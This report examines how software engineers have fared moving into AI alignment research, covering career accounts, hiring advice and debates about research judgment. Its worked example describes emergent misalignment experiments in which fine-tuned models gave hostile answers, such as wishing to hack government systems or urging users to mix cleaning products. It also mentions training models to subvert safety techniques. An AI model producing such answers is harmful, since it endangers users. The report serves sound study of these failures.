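# Software engineers who became alignment researchers and how they fared

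## What alignment teams do and where engineers fit in

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do this work, as do universities and nonprofits such as METR and FAR.AI. Since about 2017, organisations in the field have hired software engineers from ordinary industry jobs, often people who had never published a paper, and bootcamps (courses of a few weeks, usually full-time) have opened to retrain them. People in the field disagree about how well this works. Some think a strong engineer can contribute within months. Others think writing the code is the easier part, and that learning which experiments to run and how to interpret the results takes much longer.

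The work exists because a language model's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. Developers choose the training data and the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numerical parameters, and the resulting behaviour can surprise them. Engineers can't trace a fault in that behaviour to a line in a file, as they are used to doing with other software.

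Some alignment researchers work on theory. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide, divides this work into mathematical and conceptual kinds. Mathematical work ends in a theorem, a counterexample or a new formal framework, while conceptual work is largely reasoning about how hypothetical systems would behave. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described his own conceptual work as thinking up good properties for algorithms to have, checking whether algorithms have them, and looking for algorithms that do. Such work may involve very little programming.

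Empirical alignment research means running experiments on trained models. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gives a fair picture of the range of work. The team looks for ways to supervise models more capable than their supervisors, trains models with deliberate flaws to study how such flaws arise, and assesses new models before release. Daily work can include writing scripts that generate test questions, or training a model to subvert a safety technique and measuring how often it succeeds.

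Engineers have far more openings in empirical research than in theoretical research. In May 2022 the guide's author knew of only one organisation, Xu's, that offered supporting roles in theoretical work, while DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research all offered them in empirical work.

### One experiment from start to finish

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a finished language model further on a small dataset, a process called fine-tuning, to make it write insecure code. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, one of the team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had predicted it.

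Other researchers soon produced the effect with other narrow datasets, including one made up entirely of unusual aesthetic preferences. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a blog post from later in 2025, describes a follow-up experiment that one person ran alone in an afternoon, with Anthropic's model Claude writing nearly all the code.

The experimenter began with the question in the title, whether any odd dataset would have the same effect, and tested it with answers that were correct and harmless but scatological, such as "dog poo" for something one might find on a pavement. Choosing this question required knowing the earlier results and seeing what they left open, but no programming.

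The experimenter then built the training data by giving Claude five examples and asking for a file of 250. After some further prompting, Claude produced 203, and the experimenter kept 200. A separate instance of Claude checked the answers for harmful content and found none. The data was for an OpenAI model, so using Claude to write it also helped avoid a scientific problem: a model can pick up traits from text generated by a closely related model, even when the text looks harmless.

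The experimenter trained a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, by sending the file to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and accepting the default settings. The experimenter then gave the fine-tuned model and the unmodified one eight questions from the original study, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Each model answered each question 200 times, for a total of 3,200 answers, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and the harmful ones are rare. A third model scored every answer for harmfulness and coherence, and the experimenter threw out the incoherent ones. Any web developer would recognise this part of the work, which involves formatting a file, calling an outside service, looping over requests and storing the results.

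Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmless, but it gave harmful ones much more often than the original model did. Some expressed a wish to hack into government systems, and others encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products. The experimenter concluded that almost anything could trigger the effect.

Readers could not make sense of the box plot because the scoring model had effectively rounded its scores to multiples of five. Most answers had scored exactly 5, so the boxes had collapsed into a flat line. This was an ordinary bug, and a scatter plot fixed it. Evans, commenting under the post, raised a problem with the experiment's comparison. Fine-tuning can push a model to 1–2% misaligned answers on these questions even when the data is benign, so the scatological model needed to be compared with one fine-tuned on similar questions and normal answers. The experimenter built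 that control with the same settings, and the scatological model still came out worse.

The experimenter noticed a weakness in the control. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the text it is learning from. It started at about 6 nats for the scatological data and about 3 for the control data, and both ended near 1. The scatological training had therefore changed the model two to three times as much, which might explain part of the difference. Another reader then reworked the dataset in mystical language and ran it through the same code. The loss started even higher, at around 7, yet the model showed less misalignment. This counts against the amount of change as the whole explanation, though one casual run is not enough to rule it out. The first conclusion was certainly too broad, because a member of the original team pointed out that training on neither secure code nor popular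 aesthetic preferences had produced the effect.

As a next step, one reader proposed measuring whether the training had strengthened the model's internal representation of harmfulness. The experimenter put the matter aside for at least eight weeks.

The middle of the project and the repair of the plot were software work, but picking the question, seeing the need for a control and then distrusting that control were not. Software work would make up a larger share at a large laboratory, because in this project OpenAI's service handled nearly all the machinery of training. Teams that train large models themselves need people who can split a network too big for one processor across many, or reorganise a tangled codebase so that experiments run faster. The 2022 guide lists such jobs under software engineering, and some of them require no knowledge of machine learning.

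### Research judgment

The steps that were not software work require research judgment, which is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, scope a project, interpret ambiguous results and decide what to try next. Many researchers call this "research taste", though some use that term more narrowly. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* defines taste as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing, which covers only the first of these abilities. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, describes a broader set of skills in its 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Under "research science", it asks for people who reliably notice subtle flaws in method, can turn a confusing or ill-posed question into a useful proposal, and ask whether a finding will hold for future models.

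The afternoon project had all of these parts. The experimenter chose the question and kept it small enough for one sitting. Evans supplied the missing comparison. Several people tried to interpret the result but had not agreed on an explanation when the discussion tailed off.

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment after noticing something odd. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley recalls that the insecure-code experiment had sat in a backlog of failures because OpenAI's system had rejected the training file. He cleaned up the file and tried again. He wanted to see whether the model could describe the kind of code it wrote, but while playing with it he also asked how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself surprisingly low. A colleague, Anna Sztyber, suggested checking whether the model really was misaligned. It refused a plainly dangerous request, but when asked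 for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer.

Betley thinks the team was very lucky, and the details he gives support this. The published wording of that last question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, and the effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000. He does not know why he asked about alignment. This is one participant's recollection of a success, so it cannot show how often equally attentive people investigate an odd answer and find nothing.

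### Research engineers, research scientists and members of technical staff

Research engineers mainly build and run experiments, often on questions someone else has chosen. Research scientists are also expected to choose the questions and lead the project. *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a short explainer, adds that scientist posts typically require a PhD or first-author papers at leading conferences, and that on some teams the two jobs are the same.

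How much the title matters depends on the employer. In 2022, according to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, DeepMind had separate titles for scientists and engineers and required a PhD only for scientists. Engineers there could lead a project if they persuaded their manager and collaborators it was worth pursuing, but leading was an explicit part of the job only for scientists. OpenAI and Anthropic called everyone a "member of technical staff". Wherever they worked, most people who led projects had PhDs, although the guide mentions ten who did not.

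Anthropic has gone furthest in denying the distinction between engineers and researchers. Anthropic's *Join the team making AI safe*, an earlier version of its careers page, said that large models had dissolved the old boundary between engineering and research, but that applicants still fell into two clusters and the company had built its interviews around them. The current page, Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, still advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers. It says that every Anthropic paper has engineers among its authors, often as first author, and that about half the technical staff arrived with no machine-learning experience. That last figure covers the whole company, not the alignment teams specifically, and about half the staff have PhDs, so a newcomer to machine learning may well be a trained physicist.

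Other employers have merged the titles but still hire for different mixes of skills. METR now takes all applications for its researcher posts through one advertisement, but it lists research science, research execution and software engineering separately and does not expect every candidate to have all three. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* advertisement, for people who run its tests on new models, requires software engineering and lists research taste as a "nice to have". According to FAR.AI's *Research Engineer* advertisement, its engineers build and run the experiments, share authorship of the papers and may propose directions of their own. FAR.AI also invites applications from strong software engineers who are new to machine learning. Google DeepMind was still using the older title in July 2026. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires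 at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or research, and some experience of working with research teams. That last requirement could exclude an engineer who has only built commercial products.

Advertisements show whom an employer is willing to consider. Who gets the job, and who ends up choosing the questions, are separate matters.

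### Who counts as an engineer who moved

In this report, a software engineer who moved into alignment research is someone who had worked as a paid programmer in industry and had little or no research record when they made the move. This excludes new graduates and scientists who learned to program while doing research. Engineers who took a bootcamp or fellowship as part of the move still count.

Jan Betley is a clear case of a software engineer who became an alignment researcher. He worked as a software developer for over a decade before switching to AI safety in 2023, and he went through a bootcamp called ARENA, according to *Jan Betley*, a profile published by MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Several other well-known examples, including Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, had begun a PhD. Because they already had some research experience, their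 success is weaker evidence about what an engineer straight from industry can do.

Evidence about these career moves comes from engineers' own accounts, bootcamps' surveys of their participants, interviews with employers about what they look for and whom they struggle to find, and the author lists of published papers. Author lists show that an engineer took part, but seldom who had the idea.

All of these sources undercount people who tried to enter the field and failed. Those people have little reason to publish an account, may not answer a course's follow-up survey, and are not named on papers. The documented cases therefore probably make the move look easier than it is, though nobody has measured by how much.

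## The case that strong engineers can contribute within months

Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, who had both left PhD programmes for engineering jobs in AI, made the optimistic case in a November 2018 interview. Ziegler worked on OpenAI's safety team and Olsson at Google Brain, a machine-learning research group. The interview, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), compares the six weeks Ziegler spent preparing for his job with the six years his doctorate might have taken. Ziegler and Olsson both thought others could follow them.

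### Ziegler's six weeks

Ziegler started with strong programming skills and only basic knowledge of machine learning. In early 2018 he asked Dario Amodei, who led the safety team, what to study. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning and told him to read them and implement some. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game.

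Ziegler and a housemate read one or two papers a day from the list but did not finish it. Olsson's written companion to the interview, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), reports that they read 20 to 30 papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it.

They rebuilt a handful of the algorithms themselves, spending two to ten days on each. They tested each one first on a very easy task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, then on harder ones, such as Atari games. They stopped working on some algorithms once the code more or less worked, but kept improving one, called PPO, until it came close to the performance of OpenAI's public version.

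To get that close, they had to learn things the papers left out. OpenAI's version converted the game's images to grey and combined successive frames in a particular way, and copying such details helped more than fixing real bugs did. They also lost a week because a function in TensorFlow, their software library, did not pass the training signal back through one of its inputs. They found the fault by turning one term in the training up as far as it would go and seeing that nothing changed.

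Ziegler then passed OpenAI's interviews, which tested whether he could write machine-learning code quickly and get it to work. He started in May 2018 as the safety team's first research engineer. He also had an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was making a similar pitch to programmers.

The six weeks of preparation involved more work than six ordinary weeks, since the two of them worked 12 hours a day for some of that time. Olsson's guide gives the minimum for this stage as 200 hours of focused work, or five ordinary working weeks, and probably more for people with less experience. Ziegler said his knowledge was "pretty shaky" at the end and that he had skated past some of the basics in his interviews. He expected most people to need somewhat longer.

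### What an engineer takes off a researcher's hands

Ziegler thought an engineer could be useful so soon because the two jobs overlap heavily. About four months into his job, he guessed that machine-learning researchers spend maybe 75% of their time on the same work as engineers: implementing models, running experiments, tuning them and fixing bugs. Research scientists also keep up with the literature and come up with new directions.

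Ziegler mostly implemented the ideas of Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who were working out how people could supervise AI systems on questions too complicated for anyone to check directly. He said this let them think more about the design of their schemes. Taken literally, the 75% figure means a researcher who handed over all the implementation would have four times as long for everything else. Nobody can hand over all of it, because explaining an idea and going through the results also take time, but even part of that gain would matter to a team of about six. Ziegler believed that if OpenAI had not hired him, the team would have had one fewer engineer for at least the next six months.

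He often made day-to-day research decisions, such as which experiment to run next and how to make an algorithm work better. He wanted a stronger research vision of his own, partly because he thought it would improve those smaller decisions.

Olsson's argument depended more on how settled the research questions were in each area. In some areas, researchers already agreed on the questions and the tools, and a newcomer could start adding results. She gave the example of adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to label them differently but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. Someone who knew TensorFlow and could read the papers could work on new attacks and defences without first deciding what would count as progress. In other areas, nobody had settled on the questions, and Olsson said you could not just put a software engineer to work on those. Some jobs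 needed no machine learning at all. Ziegler's team had just advertised for a general software engineer to do things like build a website to collect training data from people.

Wiblin asked what fraction of software developers could make a similar move. "I'm going to go out on a limb and say most," Olsson answered. She thought the main barrier was a lack of time and money to retrain, and suggested that people who couldn't take months off learn machine learning in their current job. When Wiblin asked Ziegler whether others could make the move as fast as he had, Ziegler gave no fraction but said he didn't think many people had tried.

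Both attribute a good deal to luck. OpenAI happened to need people with Olsson's skills when she was leaving her PhD. Ziegler also knew of a couple of good software engineers who did trials on his team and decided not to continue because they found machine learning too much of a pain. Olsson's "most" is therefore best read as a guess about who could learn the work, not how many would enjoy it or find a team that was hiring.

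In 2019, Ryan Carey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who also coached people for 80,000 Hours, gave odds that varied with where an engineer had worked. Bye reports in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* that Carey thought someone with a couple of years at Google and an interest in AI had a "fair chance" of a research engineer post at a top industry lab. He thought someone with a couple of years at a less prestigious company had a fair chance of a post at a top academic lab.

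Carey advised people to start by spending a month trying to replicate a paper from a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Beginners normally needed one to six weeks full-time, and anyone who took much longer probably had to build up their skills before they could work in the field. His fallbacks included an internship, an ordinary machine-learning job, a master's degree, or three months spent replicating more papers. He thought six months of replications was much more often the right choice than six months of mathematics. He said that people who could not get an internship, a reasonably good machine-learning job or a place on a strong master's course should consider other work, and that people should not resign from a job unless they could easily find another. Ziegler agreed with this advice and added that roughly reimplementing several papers might also help.

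### Large language models and the shortage of engineers

Jones (2021) wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that Anthropic, where Jones worked, would always like more researchers, but that a shortage of great engineers was the main limit on its safety work. Several other organisations had told Jones they felt the same.

The cause was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. It did surprisingly well on a wide range of tasks, and Jones thought it plausible that it already had some of the problems people expected in more dangerous successors. Researchers who had only been able to predict such problems could now look for them and test solutions. But experiments on a model like this took hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code per project, and few people in AI safety had ever had to manage that much code.

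Jones also argued that large models required engineers from the start of a project, because the prototype itself now needed serious engineering. Many engineers imagined instead that researchers wrote a rough prototype and handed it over for engineers to clean up. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. The roles also overlapped at Anthropic, where one of the purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a communication protocol and some of the purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves.

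Jones wrote that people should apply at once if they could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library, given a few weeks, and could also give a nuanced answer when asked about AI and the future. The engineering work was very close to what Jones and his colleagues did all day. Experience with distributed systems or machine-learning papers was welcome, but several people at Anthropic had little or none.

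A developer with almost no knowledge of machine learning asked in the comments how far away that left them. Jones guessed that someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need a few months of full-time work before a lack of machine-learning knowledge stopped keeping them from a job as a machine-learning engineer. People without the mathematics would need longer, and how much longer was harder to predict.

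Another commenter pointed out that writing a real pull request means first finding something worth changing, which takes extensive knowledge of the library and its faults. Jones's test skips this step, since it covers only whether a person could write the change. Someone else was surprised to hear of a shortage when the meetups they went to were full of software engineers. Jones replied that many engineers didn't know about the need, that others lacked numerical and distributed-systems experience, and that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers". When asked what "great" meant, Jones said that several engineers in the field had tried to define it and had found nothing better than the test.

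This is a much narrower claim than Olsson's. She was guessing how many developers could learn the work, while Jones was describing whom one selective company wanted to hire. An average developer might well be able to learn the work without meeting that company's hiring bar. Jones was also recruiting, so the post is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted in 2021 but little evidence of how its recruits turned out.

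80,000 Hours took up the argument within months, adding a note to Olsson's guide in February 2022 that cited Jones. It wrote that the need for engineers seemed even greater than in 2018 and that newcomers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide had implied. Part of the reason was that a single experiment on a very large network could cost millions of dollars, so even a small gain in efficiency was worth paying an engineer for.

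### Whether the early examples were typical engineers

The main objection to these two examples is that both people had begun a PhD. Ziegler's doctorate hardly matters, because he went on leave after two weeks. His earlier record matters more. He had done strong undergraduate research, helping to prove that a file system would never lose data, and Stanford had admitted him to study machine learning even though he had almost no background in it. He described no industry job before OpenAI. Olsson had spent three years on computational neuroscience, where she learned to fit statistical models. Both later co-wrote well-known papers, but a company would have had good reason to expect more of them than of a typical web developer.

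The optimists had other examples. Olsson mentioned her colleague Tom Brown, who had built web startups, as one of the more successful research engineers she knew. Jones wrote that every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining AI safety, but did not say how many of them had also done research.

Greg Brockman, who joined the payments company Stripe as an engineer in 2010 and later co-founded OpenAI, described his own switch in *How I became a machine learning practitioner*. He recalled that he spent three years at OpenAI wanting to learn machine learning but made almost no progress, because his software skills were always in demand. In 2017 he tried to train a network to play the video game Dota 2 by imitating people, but he kept finding small bugs that had been corrupting his results. A colleague soon got better results without his code, and he never tried machine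 learning on that project again.

In November 2018 he set aside three months to study parts of the course OpenAI had written for its Fellows programme and try to build a chatbot. The model wrote long messages so slowly that he eventually changed every part of someone else's code to speed it up. This took several failed attempts, but once it worked, he understood how the whole model fitted together. By the end of the three months he felt ready for a real project, and two of OpenAI's leading researchers agreed to advise him.

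Brockman concluded that most good programmers who know the mathematics, or are willing to learn it, could learn machine learning as he did. He already believed, from OpenAI's Fellows and Scholars programmes, that engineers with solid linear algebra and probability needed only a few months of self-study. His own case is a partial answer to the objection, since he was an industry engineer and three months of study got him started. But he had spent three years among experts, and few newcomers can choose their advisers as a co-founder can. He also learned general machine learning, nothing specific to alignment.

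In 2022, Brockman wrote in *It's time to become an ML engineer* that engineers with no background in machine learning could contribute from the day they joined, but that he had seen about a 50-50 success rate among engineers entering the field. Both can be true if "contribute" covers a wide range of work. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, he said a solid engineer with no AI experience could be productive "from day one", and his first example was looking after the computing infrastructure. He thought doing well at machine learning itself depended mostly on humility, and that the engineers who succeeded were happy to be wrong and did not push their own solutions before they understood the field. The 50-50 figure is modest for someone who was asking engineers to apply, though it is unclear whether it covers only people OpenAI had hired or everyone he had seen try.

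### Who still holds the view

Jones's post is now five years old. In 2025 a reader asked for updates in the comments, and the thread shows no reply.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, argues in a blog post for graduates of its technical course that engineers can already contribute without deep expertise in machine learning. The post cites Jones and mentions METR's research on the length of tasks AI can complete, so it dates from 2025 or later. BlueDot suggests that engineers can scale an experiment from 1,000 examples to millions, raise the use of expensive processors from 30% to 90%, or build the tools that researchers use every day. It adds that most of this work doesn't require knowing how to design a loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise), because engineers can get the context they need by asking researchers good questions.

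BlueDot also thinks engineers can do small studies of their own, such as replicating a paper with one variable changed. Leading a research direction or inventing a new training method takes far more expertise, and BlueDot advises engineers whose strengths lie elsewhere not to push themselves into that work. The post's author works in neither engineering nor AI safety research and relied on the experience of people who do.

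Anthropic still agrees with much of what Jones wrote. On its careers page, it gives the same reason Jones did for engineers to apply as engineers, which is that they are assessed on what they do best. It also promises them as much input into the company's direction as anyone else. Its fellowship, which has cohorts in 2026, offers funding and mentorship to promising technical people regardless of previous experience.

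But the requirements for a permanent post on the alignment team look stricter than they did in 2021. Anthropic describes a good fit as someone with significant engineering experience who has also contributed to empirical AI research. A strong engineer straight from a software company could pass Jones's pull-request test but lack that research experience. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told an interviewer the company now hires more people with long experience than it used to. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also wanted people who could start work with little help, including engineers who could make sound design decisions about complex systems.

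There is also far more competition now. Jones was appealing for applicants, whereas many research fellowships now accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even though 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to complete one in 2026. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a recent guide by someone who made the move, tells newcomers to expect learning and job hunting to take about a year in total. Jones's estimate of a few months may still be right for learning the machine learning alone, but an engineer who quits to make the move should have savings for the full year.

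## The case that research judgment is the harder thing to acquire

Some people think the harder part of becoming an alignment researcher is learning which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, and that years of writing software teach little of this. They can accept both Ziegler's six weeks and the more recent estimate of a year, because those figures measure how long it takes to learn machine learning and find a job. In their view, an engineer may well be useful within months, but mostly on questions that somebody else has chosen.

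### Why experiments are harder to learn from than programs

Software work usually starts from a known goal. Suppose an engineer has to stop a shop's website from charging some customers twice. Everyone agrees on what the site should do, the engineer can see the effect of a code change within minutes, and a test that places an order and counts the charges shows when the job is done. Some software faults take weeks to find, but the engineer still has a correct behaviour to aim for.

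Suppose a researcher trains a model to admit when it doesn't know something, and the model turns out no more candid than before. The labels in the training file may have been swapped, which is a bug. The test questions may have been so easy that the model knew every answer, which is a bad setup. Or the hypothesis may be false, and this kind of training doesn't make models candid. All three produce the same result, and no error message distinguishes them. Positive results can mislead too. The experiment with scatological answers looked convincing until Evans pointed out that it lacked a fair comparison.

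This ambiguity limits how much a researcher can learn from a single failure. Suppose the researcher gives the hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and thinks there is a 40% chance that some fault in the code or setup would hide a real effect. If no effect appears, the chance that the hypothesis is true falls only to about 29%. If the chance of a hidden fault were 5%, the same result would lower it to about 5%. An engineer who writes reliable code contributes to the science by removing some of that doubt, but reliable code doesn't fix test questions that are too easy.

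Engineers have mostly practised reaching results they knew were possible. A researcher also has to judge whether a result is possible, whether it would matter, and when to give up on it. An excellent engineer may have had almost no practice at making these judgments.

### Rahtz's eight months

Matthew Rahtz (2018) describes running into this difference in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. As a side project, he was trying to reproduce 2017 work in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained an agent on human feedback instead of a ready-made score. People compare pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour, a network called the reward predictor learns from their choices, and the agent is trained to earn the reward the network predicts.

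Rahtz had programmed before and had access to his university's computing cluster, but he mentions no job in industry, so he does not count as an engineer who changed careers. His account is still evidence about how well a programmer's habits work in machine learning.

He expected the project to take three months, which he considered a pessimistic estimate, and it took about eight. Much of the overrun came from events outside the project. He spent most of his time on the project itself debugging. Getting the system to work in one supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

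One problem held him up for a couple of months. He had forgotten to normalise some of the images, which means rescaling them to a standard range, and there was a similar problem with the rewards. The reward predictor's accuracy looked fine, so he had no clue to the cause. Then he tried feeding in the difference between successive frames, and training improved far more than he could explain. He was tempted to accept the improvement and move on, but he looked into it and realised that taking the difference had set the unchanging background to zero. That was a clue that the inputs had been wrongly scaled.

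Even success was hard to interpret. While tidying up his code, he found he had implemented one component incorrectly, but fixing it broke training completely. Near the end, he reran a job that had worked, using the same settings, and it succeeded only one time in three.

Rahtz started out debugging as he always had, by trying the first plausible fix. This is sensible when a test takes seconds, because testing an idea is quicker than thinking it through. But training an agent to win reliably at the video game Pong took up to ten hours, so a few wrong guesses could use up a week. He began spending up to an hour working out every possible cause before he started a run, and at one point he spent several days just thinking. He also kept a detailed log of his hypotheses, what each run was meant to test, and the results, because he sometimes had to compare notes made weeks apart. Before each run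 he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed, and fixed any problems that came to mind.

By the end of the project, Rahtz felt that his machine-learning engineering had improved a lot, but his research ability, which he had set out to improve, had improved little. He came to think that the much harder part of research was finding ideas that were interesting but also tractable and concrete. Reading influential papers and writing critical analyses of them might have taught him more. His experience is a warning about Carey and Ziegler's advice that newcomers prepare by replicating papers. Replication may prepare people well for a research engineer's job but teach them little about choosing a question.

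This was one person's project in a field where training is notoriously unreliable. Irpan (2018), who worked on deep reinforcement learning, had several times watched people try it for the first time, and all of them underestimated how hard it was. Rahtz's delays are a poor guide to the language model experiments that now take only an afternoon. But he had an advantage over most researchers, because he knew from the original paper that the method could work. When training failed, he could look for a mistake of his own, whereas someone testing a new idea also has to consider that the idea may be wrong.

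### What judgment consists of and how long it takes

*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* distinguishes research leads, who choose the projects, from research contributors, who carry them out. In its account, each needs some of the other's skill, so it lists "strong" research taste as a requirement for leads in empirical work and "moderate" taste for contributors. The guide copied almost all of its account of the roles from the *FAQ* (2021) by Rohin Shah, who heads the safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind.

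80,000 Hours gives similar advice in *AI safety technical research*. It says strong software engineers could apply for contributor roles right away, even with no background in machine learning, while getting into a top-10 machine-learning PhD program would put someone on track to become a lead. So someone can believe that judgment is harder to acquire and still want to hire plenty of engineers. People disagree about how many of those engineers will go on to choose research questions.

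Judgment matters throughout a project, not only in choosing the question, and small advantages multiply. If a project depends on five decisions in a row, a researcher who gets each one right 80% of the time will get all five right about 33% of the time. For a researcher who gets each one right 60% of the time, the figure is about 8%. A bad decision does less damage in a real project because people can correct it, but every correction takes time.

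People learn to code faster than they learn research judgment because the feedback comes sooner. A researcher finds out within minutes or hours whether the code runs, but may need months to find out whether the project was worth starting. An answer every working hour adds up to nearly 2,000 a year, compared with four a year if each takes three months. Those four are also hard to interpret, since a good idea can fail through bad luck. Newcomers can also become very confident in their ideas well before they can recognise the bad ones.

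An experienced mentor can comment on ten research ideas in an hour, while testing just one might take a month. A newcomer who writes down a guess beforehand can see exactly where their judgment differs from the mentor's. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* says that the most important thing for becoming a good research lead is to have a great researcher as a mentor and to practise in a good environment. People most often find this in a PhD, though sometimes in industry, and the guide suggests that this is why most leads have PhDs.

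Selection could explain some of that pattern. The same guide estimates that applicants need roughly one first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a leading conference for a decent chance at a top-20 machine-learning PhD. Many students have therefore shown research ability before they start the PhD and might have become leads without it.

A graduate student writing as technicalities (2022) questioned the value of PhDs in *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* The student had enrolled mainly to acquire taste by seeing hundreds of good research decisions, but put the chance that a PhD improves someone's taste at only about 20% in general, and about 70% with an available supervisor who has good taste. Shah replied that for Berkeley students, the case he knew best, the chance of at least some improvement was about 95% either way. The student then suggested that a better test was whether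 a PhD improves taste more than four or more years of independent work fitted around a full-time job.

Nobody in the discussion had data on this. The student proposed randomly assigning people who were undecided about a PhD offer, an idea they called "slow and daft". The belief that judgment takes years to acquire rests on experienced researchers' impressions and on who currently leads projects. Both are reasons to take the belief seriously, but neither shows how long a capable engineer would need.

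### Whether engineers can learn judgment faster

Shah's reply also suggested that one way a PhD might improve taste without much help from the supervisor is that students try lots of ideas quickly and learn from the consequences. Engineers could do this without a PhD, and perhaps faster. If a strong programmer can test an idea in two days and a weak one needs ten, the strong programmer gets five results for every one the other gets. Fewer of those results will be caused by bugs, so the strong programmer also learns more from each one.

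Marius Hobbhahn, who was doing a PhD, wrote in the same discussion that people could learn most of a PhD's skills elsewhere "with less suffering". He usually recommended research jobs in industry instead. *AGI safety career advice* recommends starting deep learning research with no more than first-year undergraduate mathematics, and calls coding skill a much more important prerequisite. People can pick up many of the ideas behind alignment as they go, especially in engineering-heavy roles.

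But coding faster does not shorten a ten-hour training run, and Rahtz made better progress after he started running fewer experiments and thinking about them longer. Research engineers also often test other people's ideas, so they see how decisions turn out without having made them. They can get some practice at making decisions by predicting the result or deciding privately what they would do next. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* says research engineers can gradually become research leads, but warns that they have less time for research than PhD students do.

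The reply is therefore most convincing for smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run next, where a fast programmer does get more practice. It is weaker for choosing a research direction, because even the fastest programmer may wait months to find out whether the choice was good.

It is also debatable how much more work the field needs on choosing research questions. Shah told Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that implementing safety work within the competing constraints of a frontier AI company was a bigger challenge than figuring out what work to do. That could create more useful work for engineers who never lead a research project. Not all of it would be programming, because someone also has to persuade the company to accept the tradeoffs.

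### Where the two views part

Both sides agree that engineers can build things researchers need. They disagree, or would make different predictions, on six points:

- Whether engineering skill carries over into theoretical research. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* calls for "extremely strong" research taste in theoretical leads, because reality gives them so little feedback. Running experiments quickly is not much of an advantage there, so an engineer would have to bring something else, such as a habit of precise reasoning.
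- Which engineering habits help with experiments. Careful records and reliable code should help anywhere, but Rahtz had to give up trying the first plausible fix.
- Whether judgment comes after entry. Optimists expect engineers to pick it up on the job. Sceptics expect many of them to go on carrying out other people's ideas.
- What short courses add. A course can set dozens of exercises with known answers in a few weeks, which is good practice at implementation. It has little time to show anyone whether a research question was worth months of work.
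- What employers observe. If the sceptics are right, managers should find good programmers easier to hire than people with good judgment, and some hiring managers do call judgment the most elusive skill.
- Whether coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code with little human help, change the answer. They could make an engineer's speed less valuable by giving it to everyone. They could also let newcomers run many more experiments, and so learn judgment sooner.

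## Programmers recruited for theoretical research at MIRI, 2017 to 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, should have been a good place to see whether strong programmers can speed up theoretical alignment research. It had worked on the theory of alignment for years, and in 2017 it started new research that involved writing software and set out to hire programmers for it. MIRI found some very good ones, though fewer than it wanted, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in the research.

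### Why MIRI wanted programmers

MIRI thought nobody understood ideas such as "optimisation", or "aiming" an AI system at a goal, well enough to build a very powerful system safely. It called its remedy deconfusion, meaning work on a topic until people can think about it without accidentally talking nonsense. Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director at the time, gave infinity as an example in *2018 Update*. In 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about infinity, but later mathematicians worked out clear concepts that students can now learn.

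MIRI's earlier research was mostly mathematical. Its researchers studied, for instance, how a system could reason about a world that is larger than the system and contains it. The new directions were better suited to experiments in code, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). The most ambitious was to find a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. Gradient descent works well but produces systems that are hard to understand. MIRI wanted a method whose results people could understand from the start, even if it was slower.

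The researchers planned to test their intuitions by building software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with a strict system of types. A type labels the kind of data a piece of code takes in or returns. The compiler checks that the types fit together and rejects many mistakes before the program runs.

Soares believed that the work of excellent engineers would now convert efficiently into research progress. Until then, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician. He also thought the new work made it clearer what to try next, so new hires could match MIRI's research taste less closely than before, though he still wanted a fairly close match. If he was right, programmers could contribute without much research judgment of their own, because the leaders could supply most of it.

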